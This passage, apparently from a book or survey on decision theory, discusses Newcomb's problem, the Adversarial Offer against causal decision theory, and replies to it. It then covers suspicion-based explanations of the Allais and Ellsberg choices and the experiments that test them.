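If the offeror guesses the agent's choice well, her choice is evidence about what he has done, even though it can't affect it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A highly accurate predictor put the million in the opaque box only if he predicted that she would leave the transparent one.

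*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives an argument for each choice. If she takes only the opaque box, the predictor most likely foresaw this and she will get the million. But he has already either put the million in that box or not, so taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more in either case.

*Evidential decision theory* supports the first argument, since it uses the probability of each state given that the agent chooses the act. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it would bring about, which supports the second. In the version that *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) describes, the agent considers how likely the opaque box would be to hold a million if she took only that box. Since her choice can't change the past, this is her probability that the million is already there.

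"The probability of the state given the act" can be understood in two ways, which give different answers when the offeror is a predictor. They give the same answer with the referee, because the purchase would cause the interference, and both theories put her chance of winning at p(1 − m).

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) turn this difference into a commercial offer, the Adversarial Offer. A seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each. The buyer can buy one or neither and cares only about her average winnings. Yesterday the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box he predicted she would not buy. Both believe his prediction is right with probability 0.75. She has no way to make a random choice that he can't predict.

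| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She buys box 1 | empty | $3 |
| She buys box 2 | $3 | empty |
| She buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Whichever box she buys has only a 25% chance of holding $3. Its expected value is 75 cents, so she loses 25 cents on average. Under evidential decision theory, which uses this 25% figure, she should buy nothing.

Causal decision theory uses her probabilities for what is in the boxes before she takes her own choice into account. At least one box contains money whatever the seller predicted, so her probabilities for money in box 1 and money in box 2 must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be ½ or more. By this calculation, that box is worth at least $1.50, and buying it seems to gain her at least 50 cents. For example, suppose she gives the three predictions in the table probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Box 2 then has a 0.7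 chance of holding $3, which makes it worth $2.10, so she buys it. Once she has paid, she can infer that the seller probably predicted her choice. The box is now worth 75 cents to her, and she regrets the purchase.

The same arithmetic favored buying one of the two tickets on last night's match, and it was sound there because nobody had arranged the result according to which ticket the woman would choose. She also can't avoid the loss by asking what the seller's offer reveals, as she did with her colleague, because this seller makes the offer whatever he has predicted, so the informative evidence is her own choice.

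### Paying to avoid one's own decision

Oesterheld and Conitzer then extend the offer to produce a guaranteed loss. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays him 20 cents. She can't commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday. If she follows causal decision theory, she expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays the 20 cents. She could have kept her money by refusing both offers.

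Her reasoning on Monday isn't at fault, because someone who followed evidential decision theory that day would also pay if she knew she would follow causal decision theory on Tuesday.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a Dutch book, a term that usually assumes a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent. They meet this condition by having a third person predict the agent's choice and fill the boxes, which the seller then sells without looking inside. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski constructs a related Dutch book against an agent whose causal and evidential expectations differ. The agent makes one bet as part of her decision, using her causal expectations, and is offered another immediately afterwards, when the decision has become part of her evidence.

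### Becoming unpredictable

The seller only has to predict the buyer's choice slightly better than chance, which is a reply to a defender of causal decision theory who could object that nobody can predict people well enough to run this business. If he predicts which box she will buy 55% of the time, he can put $2.10 in the other one instead of $3. She will still think that one of the boxes is worth at least $1.05, but the one she buys will be worth about 95 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. By October 2020, one online program had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

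If the buyer chooses by tossing a fair coin that the seller can't predict, he will guess her box correctly only half the time. The original boxes are then worth $1.50 on average, so she gains 50 cents. This is a good defence, but causal decision theory gives her no reason to use it. Under that theory, she should buy whichever box seems better, and if they seem equally good, tossing a coin is no better than taking the first in alphabetical order. The defence is also unavailable to a deterministic computer program whose source code the seller has read.

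The seller can also punish randomising. Suppose he can see her toss the coin and empties both boxes if she does. Tossing it would then cause her to lose about $1 whenever she bought a box, so causal decision theory would advise against it. She would again choose a box directly, and the seller would profit as before.

### Deliberating until beliefs settle

Another reply is that the buyer stopped thinking too soon. She calculated the value of box 2 before she had decided to buy it, and her decision changed that value. She should therefore take her own inclinations into account as they form. Philosophers call an option *ratifiable* if it is still the best by causal decision theory's standards once the agent knows she will choose it.

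In the Adversarial Offer, no option is ratifiable. If the agent knows that she will buy one box, the other probably holds the money. If she knows that she will buy neither, both probably hold money and she should buy one. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* discusses the philosopher William Harper's rule that an agent should discard every option that isn't ratifiable and choose the best of the rest at the last moment of deliberation, but here no options would remain.

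Wolfgang Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* defends causal decision theory against Oesterheld and Conitzer. He rejects their assumption that the theory judges options by the agent's beliefs before she deliberates. In his version, whatever she chooses should maximise expected utility by her beliefs at the moment of choice. She can't rationally settle on either box or on buying nothing, so she should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she makes a profit on average, has no reason to pay on Monday, and does better than an evidential decision theorist, who buys nothing.

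If the seller can foresee how the buyer's deliberation will end, no state of mind is stable, not even indecision. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, but he can also understand the view that there is no rational verdict here. On that view, it would be reasonable for the buyer to pay the 20 cents on Monday if she expected to buy a box on Tuesday. Schwarz's reply works well against a mediocre predictor, but against a good one it relies on an intuition that doesn't follow from his theory.

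### Refusing such trades

The buyer could instead try to avoid these deals by carrying out whatever plan she would have committed to at the start. On Monday she has four plans to compare: pay the 20 cents, buy box 1, buy box 2 or buy nothing. Buying nothing is certain to leave her 20 cents richer than paying to cancel, so she doesn't pay. But this rule doesn't help her if Tuesday's offer is the only decision she faces, because she has no earlier plan to follow.

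The rule also makes her choices depend on trivial details. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. The predictor observes her on Friday, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. Committing on Thursday to take one box would have influenced the prediction, so under the rule she takes one box on Saturday. If she had no decision to make about the peppermint, her first decision would come after the prediction, and she would take both boxes.

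The buyer can also refuse both boxes if she gives up having a single probability for each state. She might consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 probably is, and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Both boxes then look like bad purchases, so she keeps her dollar. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because doing so gains her $1,000 on every set. The same rule suited the victim of the hostile offeror, who also valued each bet at its least favourable probability. Oesterheld and Conitzer treat it as a promising way to repair causal decision theory. However, it requires abandoning subjective expected utility, under which she would always accept at least one of two bets like these.

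### Whether losing money shows irrationality

Causal decision theorists have long accepted that their theory can leave people poorer. Schwarz argues that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is rational. Most people who take both leave with $1,000 and almost all who take one leave with $1 million, but that is because the predictor gave the one-boxers better options.

Causal decision theorists can defend their choice in Newcomb's problem by pointing out that if the opaque box is empty, they can't get the million whatever they do. Oesterheld and Conitzer designed the Adversarial Offer to avoid this defence. The buyer can refuse and lose nothing, but she chooses a trade with an expected loss. Few people will ever meet Newcomb's predictor, because it gives money away, whereas a seller who can predict causal decision theorists has a financial reason to look for them.

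Defenders can also say that people may reasonably judge the same plan differently at different times. Before Newcomb's predictor examines her, a causal decision theorist would pay to commit herself to taking one box. Afterwards she would take both boxes, because she can no longer influence the prediction. Evidential decision theory has similar reversals. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that in the version with the Monday fee, the seller made his prediction on Sunday. She has no more influence over the boxes on Monday than on Tuesday, so a loss of influence can't explain why she pays on Monday to prevent a purchase she will think worthwhile on Tuesday.

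The certain loss also conflicts with one of the main arguments for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz states the principle behind that argument: an agent should not choose an act if she knows that some identifiable alternative would leave her better off. The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a version for sequences of acts. Paying on Monday violates the sequential version, because the buyer knows that refusing both offers would leave her 20 cents better off.

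Gallow (2021), in *Escaping the Cycle*, disputes that a bad sequence of choices must include an irrational one. In his example, which Schwarz also discusses, an agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor who foresaw both choices put nothing in the box he expected her to end up with, $100 in the one after it and a debt of $100 in the one before it. Whatever she is inclined to do, the next box is probably worth $100 more than hers, so under causal decision theory she should swap. She then probably loses $60, whereas someone who follows evidential decision theory keeps her first box and breaks even.

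According to Schwarz, Gallow compares the agent's earlier and later selves to separate people who each act reasonably but together produce a bad result, as when herders overgraze a common pasture. Schwarz doubts the comparison because herders have competing interests, while the agent's two selves want the same total. He prefers to say that the example is rigged against causal decision theorists, since the predictor puts a debt in the first box they take but leaves the first box empty for an evidential decision theorist.

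That defence is less persuasive for the Adversarial Offer. The seller's prediction determines what is in the boxes, but the buyer loses nothing by refusing, whatever the seller predicted. Schwarz himself sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right.

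## How suspicion explains the Allais and Ellsberg choices

An experimenter who offers bets on a ball or a lottery ticket is also an offeror. He usually prepares the urn, supervises the draw and pays the winnings, so a participant may wonder, like the woman who bets with the referee, whether the result will depend on which bet she picks. Kadane used this doubt to defend expected utility. He argued that neither the Allais nor the Ellsberg choices are paradoxical if the agent assigns a positive probability to the offeror behaving strategically.

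### Why the two cases threaten a norm

Kadane treats expected utility as a theory of how people should choose, and would use it for every choice under uncertainty, so he sets aside much of the evidence that people don't follow it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many such departures, but these don't by themselves show that the theory is wrong about how people should choose, just as frequent mistakes in long division are no evidence against arithmetic. The Allais and Ellsberg choices are a more serious challenge because their defenders say it is reasonable to choose this way.

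Ellsberg had some informal evidence for that claim. He asked economists and statisticians to choose among his bets, then invited them to reconsider their choices in light of Savage's axioms. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Howard Raiffa was inclined to violate them but felt guilty about it. Others decided to stand by their violations, including Savage himself, the last time Ellsberg tested him.

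A defender of expected utility can hardly call these people careless. Mongin and Baccelli distinguish two versions of the corresponding claim about the Allais bets. The weak version is that choosing A and D is not irrational, and the strong version is that for some people it is the only rational pair. Even the weak version is a problem for expected utility, which appears to forbid the pair to everyone. Kadane keeps the theory and still allows these people to be reasonable, because they need not believe everything the experimenter has told them.

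### A fourth state for the urn

According to Dominiak and Duersch's *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games* (2015), Kadane's explanation is that subjects suspect the experimenter of determining the payoffs differently from how he described. Grant and colleagues, who compare their own model to Kadane's proposal, show that a little suspicion of this kind is enough to produce the popular choices from the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones.

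The model adds a fourth state to the three colours. In this state the ball drawn isn't red, and the experimenter swaps black for yellow or yellow for black whenever the swap makes the agent lose. A bet on red loses in this state without a swap. The experimenter can defeat a bet on black by producing a yellow ball, and a bet on "red or yellow" by producing a black one. He can't defeat a bet on "black or yellow", which wins with either colour.

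Let e be her probability that he will interfere if the ball isn't red, and suppose she otherwise thinks black and yellow equally likely. Her probabilities are then ⅓ for red, (1 − e)/3 for an honest black, (1 − e)/3 for an honest yellow and 2e/3 for the fourth state. The table shows what a 3% suspicion does:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance if e = 0.03 | Wins in 300 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 0.333 | 100 |
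| Black | (1 − e)/3 | 0.323 | 97 |
| Red or yellow | (2 − e)/3 | 0.657 | 197 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0.667 | 200 |

She should bet on red in the first choice and on "black or yellow" in the second, which is the pattern most people choose. This holds for any e above zero and any utility that ranks $100 above nothing.

Without suspicion, these choices require red to be both more likely and less likely than black. If she suspects manipulation, black has an act-dependent probability of (1 − e)/3 when she bets on black and (1 + e)/3 when she bets on "red or yellow", while the chance of red is ⅓ in both cases. So red is more likely than black when she considers the first bet and less likely when she considers the second. Savage's formula still applies because the state now includes the experimenter's reaction, just as it included the referee's reaction in Karni's method.

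This differs from redefining outcomes, for example as "nothing, plus regret". Mongin and Baccelli object that redefinition saves the theory only trivially, because it stops the axioms from applying to the choices without implying that anyone will make those choices. The fourth state does imply that the agent will choose red and "black or yellow".

Ellsberg imagined a subject asking how likely it was that the experimenter had rigged the urn, and what proportion of balls he had probably set. Ellsberg treated her answers as part of her estimate of the mix, which is correct if the urn was rigged in advance. In that case, a single probability for black applies to both choices however the experimenter filled the urn, and no single probability can produce the Ellsberg choices. Suspicion can explain them only if she believes that the experimenter will react to her bet or that his choice of question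 is evidence about the urn.

A reader's comment on *The Savage theorem and the Ellsberg paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the second possibility, a selected offer. Suppose the agent thinks the urn is equally likely to hold 20 black balls and 40 yellow, or 40 black and 20 yellow. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that the experimenter knows the mix and picks the question for which the bet with the unknown chance is worse. He would then ask her to choose between red and black if there are 20 black balls, and between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" if there are 40. Otherwise, he tosses a coin to pick the question. If she hears the first question, she expects 29 black balls and should bet on red. If she hears the second, she expects 31 black balls and should bet on "black or yellow", which has 60 winning balls against an average of 59 for "red or yellow".

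This explanation works only if she doesn't know that she will face both questions about the same urn. Once she knows, she learns nothing from being asked either one. Ellsberg's subjects weren't told the full set of gambles in advance, but they had seen all of them by the time he invited them to reconsider. Those who stood by their choices then could still have feared a swap, but they could no longer cite the question itself as evidence.

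### Distrust has to be uneven

General distrust of the experimenter isn't enough to explain the pattern. If he could replace any ball with one of any colour, he could make any of the four bets lose, including the bets on red and on "black or yellow". Each chance of winning would fall by the same proportion, and the agent would again be indifferent between the two bets in each pair.

She therefore needs a reason to distrust the bets with unknown chances more than the others. A plausible reason is that swapping black and yellow balls would be harder to detect than changing the number of red ones. The experimenter has announced that 30 balls are red, which someone could check by counting them afterwards, but he has announced nothing about black and yellow that a count could contradict.

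The claim that any e above zero is enough also depends on her expecting as many black balls as yellow. If she expects 36 black balls and 24 yellow, black starts out more likely than red, and e must exceed ⅙ before she should prefer red. But balanced expectations seem common. Ellsberg reports that people tend to be indifferent between betting on yellow and betting on black.

He also reports a less frequent pattern, in which people choose black over red and "red or yellow" over "black or yellow". Suspicion can't explain this pattern, because the agent would have to believe that the experimenter might swap balls in her favour.

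### The same numbers from caution

Ellsberg had a different explanation for the popular choices, which does not involve cheating. His agent has a best estimate of the mix but doesn't fully trust it. She values each bet by a weighted average of two figures, its expected payoff on her best estimate and its expected payoff on the worst mix she can't reasonably rule out. Let ρ be the weight on the best estimate. If that estimate is 30 black and 30 yellow, and she can't rule out any mix, her values as fractions of the prize are

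black: ρ × ⅓ + (1 − ρ) × 0 = ρ/3

red or yellow: ρ × ⅔ + (1 − ρ) × ⅓ = (1 + ρ)/3.

Red stays at ⅓ and "black or yellow" at ⅔, because the mix doesn't affect them. These chances equal those in the table above when e = 1 − ρ. In Ellsberg's own illustration ρ is ¼, so his agent makes the same choices as someone who trusts her best estimate but gives a probability of ¾ to the experimenter swapping a ball that isn't red.

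Ellsberg described this agent as conservative rather than pessimistic. She acts as though the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than she thinks it is. The suspicious agent does think it is more likely, because she believes someone is working against her. An observer can't tell the two agents apart from their choices among the four bets, or even from the exact price each would pay for each bet. To tell them apart, he would have to change what the experimenter can do or gain without changing the agent's information about the urn.

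### Suspicion and the Allais bets

Suspicion can also explain the Allais choices. Option A pays $1 million for certain, so the experimenter can't cheat on it without openly breaking his promise. Options B, C and D each depend on a draw that he could rig to pay nothing. If the agent thinks he is equally likely to rig each of them, B becomes less attractive compared with A. C and D lose value in the same proportion, so her preference between them doesn't change. She can then choose D over C because she values a 10% chance of $5 million slightly more than an 11% chance of $1 million, and choose A over B because she trusts only A. The more she values $5 million relative to $1 million, the more suspicious she must be to choose A.

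This explanation again requires her to distrust some options more than others. If she thought the experimenter was as likely to withhold the certain million as a prize won in a gamble, all four options would lose value in the same proportion, and the contradiction would return.

Grant and colleagues construct a different model of these choices. If a single draw from 100 tickets settles all four options, only three combinations of prizes are possible. If the agent imagines a separate draw for each option, there are twelve. In one of these, A pays $1 million, B and C pay nothing, and D pays $5 million. Now take an agent whose utilities satisfy

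u(1) = (10/11) u(5) + (1/11) u(0).

She is indifferent between A and B, and also between C and D. If she gives this one combination slightly more probability than the stated chances imply, she will prefer A to B and D to C. A small error about the lotteries could therefore produce the Allais choices, but a suspicious person is unlikely to make this error, since the experimenter would have to pay out $5 million on D.

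### Robust experiments

Grant and colleagues argue that an experimenter can't tell how each participant pictures the situation, so they look for results that would count against a theory however the participant pictures it. They don't claim that participants are suspicious.

They describe an experiment by a table of what each bet pays in each state, and by the utilities and beliefs that the theory being tested permits. A participant's ranking of the bets is *admissible* if some permitted utility and belief would produce it. Two tables are versions of the same experiment if they have the same bets, the same possible prizes for each bet and the same admissible rankings. The three-state and four-state urns are versions of the same experiment if every permitted belief gives the fourth state zero probability.

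Grant and colleagues then let the participant's beliefs in any version move slightly away from the permitted ones. The experiment is *robust* if no such movement, however small, makes an inadmissible ranking possible in any version. Ellsberg's urn passes a weaker test, in which the participant's doubts only shift probability among the three colours, because the popular choices stay inadmissible. It fails the full test because she may consider the fourth state possible.

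The problem arises from ties, and their main theorem gives a simple check for it. The check replaces one or more of the strict preferences in a participant's reported ranking with indifference. If the theory permits the new ranking, a vanishingly small doubt could have turned those ties into the preferences she reported. A preference can't be replaced if the worst prize from one bet is better than the best prize from the other, because no doubt about probabilities can change that comparison. An agent who thinks black and yellow equally likely is indifferent within both pairs of urn bets, and the agent with the utilities above is indifferent within both Allais pairs. Both designs fail because they record which option someone prefers but not how strongly.

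This standard is very demanding. The small change in belief can go in any direction, and nobody has to explain why a participant would hold the resulting belief, so such a change can account for the less common urn pattern as easily as the more common one. An experiment that fails the test provides weaker evidence against expected utility, but the failure is not evidence that the participants distrusted anyone.

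### Asking how much each bet is worth

Grant and colleagues repair the urn experiment by also eliciting a cash equivalent for each bet, which is the certain sum that the agent values as much as the bet. In one established method, she names a sum and the experimenter then draws a price at random. She receives the price in cash if it is at least as high as her sum and keeps the bet if it is lower, so she can't gain by naming a false sum.

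Suppose she names $33 for red, $23 for black, $57 for "red or yellow" and $67 for "black or yellow". Under expected utility with honest draws, if red is worth more than black, then "red or yellow" must be worth more than "black or yellow". Ties can no longer explain her answers, because $33 is better than $23 whatever she believes about the urn. A vanishingly small doubt can't explain gaps of $10 either, so her answers robustly violate expected utility with honest draws. Very small gaps would be less convincing, and Grant and colleagues warn that they might reflect a mistake or a lack of motivation.

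But strong suspicion can still account for these answers. If her utility is linear in money for sums of this size, the model with the fourth state predicts a gap of 100e/3 dollars in each pair, which is $1 when e = 0.03 and $10 when e = 0.3. An observer can therefore calculate how suspicious she would have to be and judge whether, for example, a 30% probability of cheating is believable. The model also predicts that the two gaps will be equal, so no value of e would fit a gap of $10 in one pair and $1 in the other. A remaining difficulty is that someone who doesn't trust the experimenter to draw a ball may not trust him to draw a price either.

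Another repair is to make the popular bet slightly worse. For example, the bet on red could pay $95 if it wins and cost the agent $5 if it loses. If she still chooses it over black, and still chooses "black or yellow", a vanishingly small doubt can't be the reason. However, the experimenter can no longer use the opposite pattern as evidence against the theory. Ellsberg informally observed something similar: many people would still rather bet on red than on yellow after one red ball was removed. For an agent who is indifferent between yellow and black, this requires 29 to be greater than 30(1 − e), so her suspicion must exceed 1 in 30, which is slightly more than the 3% in the table.

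Grant and colleagues also describe an urn example that doesn't use cash equivalents. The urn holds 200 balls, of which 66 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The balls' numbering ensures that exactly 67 are either black with an odd number or yellow with an even number, whatever the mix. Someone who likes known chances should prefer a bet on those 67 balls to a bet on the 66 red ones. She may also prefer betting on the 33 odd-numbered red balls to betting on the odd-numbered black ones, and on the 33 even-numbered red balls to the even-numbered yellow ones, because she doesn't know how many of those black or yellow balls there are.

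Expected utility can't accommodate all three preferences. The last two imply that she expects fewer than 33 odd black balls and fewer than 33 even yellow ones, but there are 67 in total. Replacing preferences with ties doesn't remove the conflict. Greater suspicion doesn't help either if it lowers her chance of winning by the same proportion in all three bets on black and yellow. Suspicion strong enough to make her prefer red in the two smaller bets would also make her prefer red in the first one.

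### Ellsberg's own condition

Ellsberg anticipated part of the suspicion account. In his doctoral thesis, which Dominiak and Duersch quote, he asked readers to imagine that the person offering the gambles knows no more than they do about the urn with the unknown mix, so that "his offers convey to you no 'information' on those contents".

This condition rules out a selected offer but not a manipulated outcome, since someone who knows nothing about the mix can still swap the ball after seeing it. But Ellsberg also specified that the ball is drawn at random. A reader who accepts both conditions has no grounds for suspicion, so for her e is zero. If she still makes the popular choices, she violates expected utility theory, as Ellsberg said.

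Laboratory experiments are much more open to Kadane's explanation. Dominiak and Duersch know of no study that fully meets Ellsberg's condition, and the usual procedure clearly violates it, because the experimenters fill the urn themselves. Some experimenters have instead let a mechanical device or the future volatility of a stock determine the mix. Even then, participants may suspect that the experimenter chose this source because he knows more about its results than they do. The popular choices in such experiments therefore do not alone show that anyone violated expected utility.

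A defender of Kadane could extend the argument to the thought experiment, since an agent told to imagine an honest draw may not believe in one. This is plausible for someone who answers quickly out of habitual caution, but less so for the people who stood by their choices after thinking them over. Ellsberg reports that they typically justify their choices by saying they know the risk with one bet and not with the other, which is a complaint about missing information rather than cheating.

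A reader can also test whether suspicion justifies her own choices by imagining that she fills the urn herself, blindfolded, from a large bag of black and yellow balls, then chooses her bet and draws the ball. If she would still make the popular choices, suspicion can't justify them. Someone who defends expected utility as a norm would then have to tell her that she is choosing badly. Raiffa took this view, and thought that people might need more practice in following Savage's axioms. Mongin and Baccelli conclude instead that expected utility requires more than rationality does.

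## Suspicion against ambiguity aversion in experiments

Ellsberg's four bets can't distinguish a suspicious agent from a merely cautious one. Economists have tried to tell them apart by changing what the person filling the urn stands to gain, and by offering a bet whose odds no mix of colours can worsen. Results of the first kind of experiment support suspicion as an explanation, while results of the second are hard to reconcile with either suspicion or the standard theory of caution.

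### The worst-case rule

That theory is *maxmin expected utility*, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. It is the worst-case rule that would let the buyer refuse both boxes in the Adversarial Offer. The agent has too little information to settle on one probability for each state, so she values each bet at its lowest expected utility over a set P of probability assignments:

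V(bet) = the minimum, over all p in P, of Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the bet in that state)

If P contains only one assignment, this is subjective expected utility.

Suppose a participant thinks that Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, holds between 20 and 40 black balls, and she judges each bet by its worst case. She chooses red over black, because red wins with 30 balls and black might win with only 20. She also chooses "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", because the first wins with 60 balls and the second might win with only 50, if 40 balls are black and 20 yellow. These are the popular choices. She assumes 20 black balls when she values the bet on black and 40 when she values the bet on "red or yellow", although both bets are on the same urn.

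Economists sometimes describe the maxmin agent as playing against a hostile Nature, which sees her bet and then picks the worst mix of balls for it. This is only a way of reading the formula, although it resembles the experimenter who swaps balls. As Dominiak and Duersch point out, the hostility is part of the agent's preferences, not her situation. A suspicious agent believes that a particular person may cheat her, and her belief should depend on what he can do and what he would gain. If his gains change while her information about the balls stays the same, her bets may change, whereas the maxmin agent's should not.

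### Friendly and hostile urn fillers

Dominiak and Duersch tested this at the University of Heidelberg between 2010 and 2013, with 169 participants. They used a smaller urn, with 10 red balls and 20 that were black or yellow. Of these participants, 104 were bettors, who made both of Ellsberg's choices and won €4 for each successful bet. The experimenter drew one ball for each choice, returning the first before drawing the second.

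In the friendly group, another participant filled the urn and earned whatever the bettor won. In the hostile group, the person filling the urn earned €12 minus whatever the bettor won. This person chose the 20 balls from a supply of 20 black and 20 yellow and couldn't change them after the bettor had bet. In the standard group, the experimenters filled the urn as usual and didn't say how.

Since the filler has to guess how she will bet, and she has to guess what he put in, Dominiak and Duersch analyse the situation as a game. They look for its Nash equilibria, which are pairs of choices where neither player would gain by changing only their own. This is how many of her two bets she wins on average:

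| Bettor's two choices | 20 black | 10 black, 10 yellow | 20 yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chances: red, then "black or yellow" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown chances: black, then "red or yellow" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Favouring black: black, then "black or yellow" | 1⅓ | 1 | ⅔ |
| Favouring yellow: red, then "red or yellow" | ⅔ | 1 | 1⅓ |

A hostile filler who expects her to favour a colour will leave that colour out. In equilibrium, he puts in ten balls of each colour and she bets either on the known chances or on the unknown ones. The equilibrium in which she bets on the unknown chances exists only if he is indifferent to risk. If he dislikes risk, he would rather put in 20 yellow balls, because she would then win exactly once. But she could exploit that by favouring yellow. With a friendly filler there are two more equilibria, in which he uses a single colour, she favours it, and both players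 earn more.

Dominiak and Duersch therefore predicted that more bettors would favour a colour in the friendly group. They argue that the maxmin rule predicts no difference, because both groups know the same about the urn. An amended rule, in which people assume the worst mix when the filler is hostile and the best when he is friendly, would still predict that the same number favour a colour in both groups, because those people have a single probability for each state. It would also predict that nobody in the friendly group bets on the known chances.

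The results matched the game better than the maxmin rule:

| Who filled the urn | Bettors who chose the known chances |
|---|---|
| Friendly participant | 7 of 31 (22.6%) |
| Hostile participant | 16 of 33 (48.5%) |
| Experimenters | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |

The friendly group differed significantly from both the hostile group (p = 0.039, Fisher's exact test) and the standard group (p = 0.004), while the hostile and standard groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.486). Most friendly bettors favoured a colour, a significantly larger share than in either of the other groups. Friendly fillers were also more likely than hostile ones to use only one colour (p = 0.023). However, the pairs often failed to pick the same colour, and the bettors earned slightly less than random choices would have earned on average.

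Dominiak and Duersch conclude that participants in a standard Ellsberg experiment treat it as a game against the experimenter. The psychologists Anton Kühberger and Josef Perner found broadly similar results in 2003, but with imagined bets and no payment.

The experiment shows that the filler's incentives matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion. Making the filler friendly removes a reason to fear him, but it also gives the bettor a new reason to favour a colour, because she may guess which one he chose. This second effect alone might explain why fewer people bet on the known chances. Paying the filler a flat fee would have separated the two effects. A defender of the maxmin rule can also object that the filler's incentives are information about the balls, and so could change the set of probabilities that a bettor considers.

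The similarity between the hostile and standard groups is also weak evidence. With only 33 people in the hostile group and 40 in the standard group, a test could easily miss a real difference of 20 percentage points. In the hostile group, 15 of the 33 bettors favoured a colour, which none of the equilibria described above predicts. Dominiak and Duersch accept that some of them probably ignored the filler.

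Their explanation also gives the bettor less reason to bet on the known chances than the fear of a swapped ball does. If she expects ten black and ten yellow balls, all four pairs of choices win equally often on average. Betting on the known chances then maximises her expected utility, but so do the other pairs.

### A bet that no mix can spoil

Letting an agent name her own colour gives her some protection against an urn that someone has filled to make one colour lose. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, went further and used a bet that doesn't depend on naming a colour. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and the other holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. The participant draws two balls from the same urn, with replacement, and wins $3 if the colours match.

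If x is the share of red balls, the chance of a match is

x² + (1 − x)² = ½ + 2(x − ½)².

This probability is ½ when the colours are equally common and higher for every other mix. With 60 red balls and 40 blue, it is 0.52. Even a hostile filler can do no worse to the participant than copy the known urn. So an agent who suspects the filler has no reason to avoid the unknown urn, and neither does a maxmin agent, whose worst case is also ½.

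Jabarian and Lazarus ran the experiment online with Americans selected to match the national population in age and sex. They analysed the answers of 708 people, after excluding 172 others for failing checks on attention, comprehension or consistency. Each participant gave a cash equivalent for each bet, usually twice, and the experimenters paid out on three of her answers chosen at random.

On average, participants valued the bet with the known urn at $1.10 and the bet with the unknown urn at $1.01, a difference of 8.5%. About 45% valued the bet with the known urn more. Random errors would lead some participants to do this, but they wouldn't produce such a large difference in the averages.

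Jabarian and Lazarus give more prominence to the 55% of participants who valued a single draw from the known urn, on a colour of their choice, more highly than two draws from the unknown one. But that comparison also changes the number of balls drawn. Participants valued the single draw at $1.18 and two draws from the known urn at $1.10, although both bets win half the time. Part of the 55% therefore reflects a dislike of two-ball bets, so the 45% is better evidence about ambiguity aversion.

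Some participants may not have realised that an uneven mix helps them. To check this, Jabarian and Lazarus asked 179 of them to value two-ball bets on urns with partly known contents. They valued an urn with between 40 and 60 red balls out of 100 at $0.99, one with at least 60 at $1.32 and one with at least 95 at $2.08. Of these participants, 147 ranked the three bets correctly or gave ties. This group disliked the unknown urn as much as the others did, although only half of them had seen the extra questions before valuing it.

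People can easily see that two balls will probably match if 95 out of 100 are red, but it is harder to see that a large majority of either colour helps when they don't know which colour it is. Participants also struggled with related probabilities. They put a value of $0.98 on a bet that three balls from the known urn would match, although it wins only one time in four and pays $0.75 on average. Jabarian and Lazarus concede that people may not think in terms of probabilities unless a question more or less states them. So their evidence that participants understood the bets is good for the simpler ones but weaker for the one that matters most.

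### What the experimenter could still do

The two-ball bet protects the participant against anything the experimenter does to the mix before the first draw, but not if he can change the urn between the draws. For example, after she draws a red ball, he could replace the rest with blue ones.

A fairly small suspicion of this kind would explain the average prices. Suppose she values small sums in proportion to their amount. If she thinks two balls from the unknown urn would match half the time without cheating, a probability of about 8% that he will force a mismatch would lower the bet's value from $1.10 to $1.01. If she thinks every mix is equally likely, the bet should win about two times in three without cheating, and she would have to think the probability of cheating is about 31% to value it at $1.01. In either case, she must trust the known urn more.

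Jabarian and Lazarus tested for this fear by letting another group draw one ball from each urn. If the unknown urn comes first, the experimenter gains nothing by changing it afterwards, because the second ball comes from the known urn and matches the first half the time. If the unknown urn comes second, the experimenter can see the first ball and arrange a mismatch. Participants who feared this should have preferred to draw from the unknown urn first. There was no significant difference between the two orders. The group should have been large enough to detect a difference of 8 cents, which is about what the fear would have to produce.

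Some participants may have believed that the experimenter refilled the urn between draws without trying to make them lose. Jabarian and Lazarus couldn't rule this out, but that belief doesn't explain the result, because the two balls would still match at least half the time if the experimenter used the same procedure for both fillings.

They also set out the assumptions needed for these answers to refute Savage's theory. Savage allows an agent to believe anything consistent with the laws of probability, including that two balls from the unknown urn will always differ in colour. The answers contradict his theory only if she also considers red and blue equally likely from the known urn and believes that the two draws from the unknown urn are independent once its contents are fixed. The experiment therefore counts against expected utility only for people who believe its instructions, though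 they need to trust the draws rather than whoever filled the urn.

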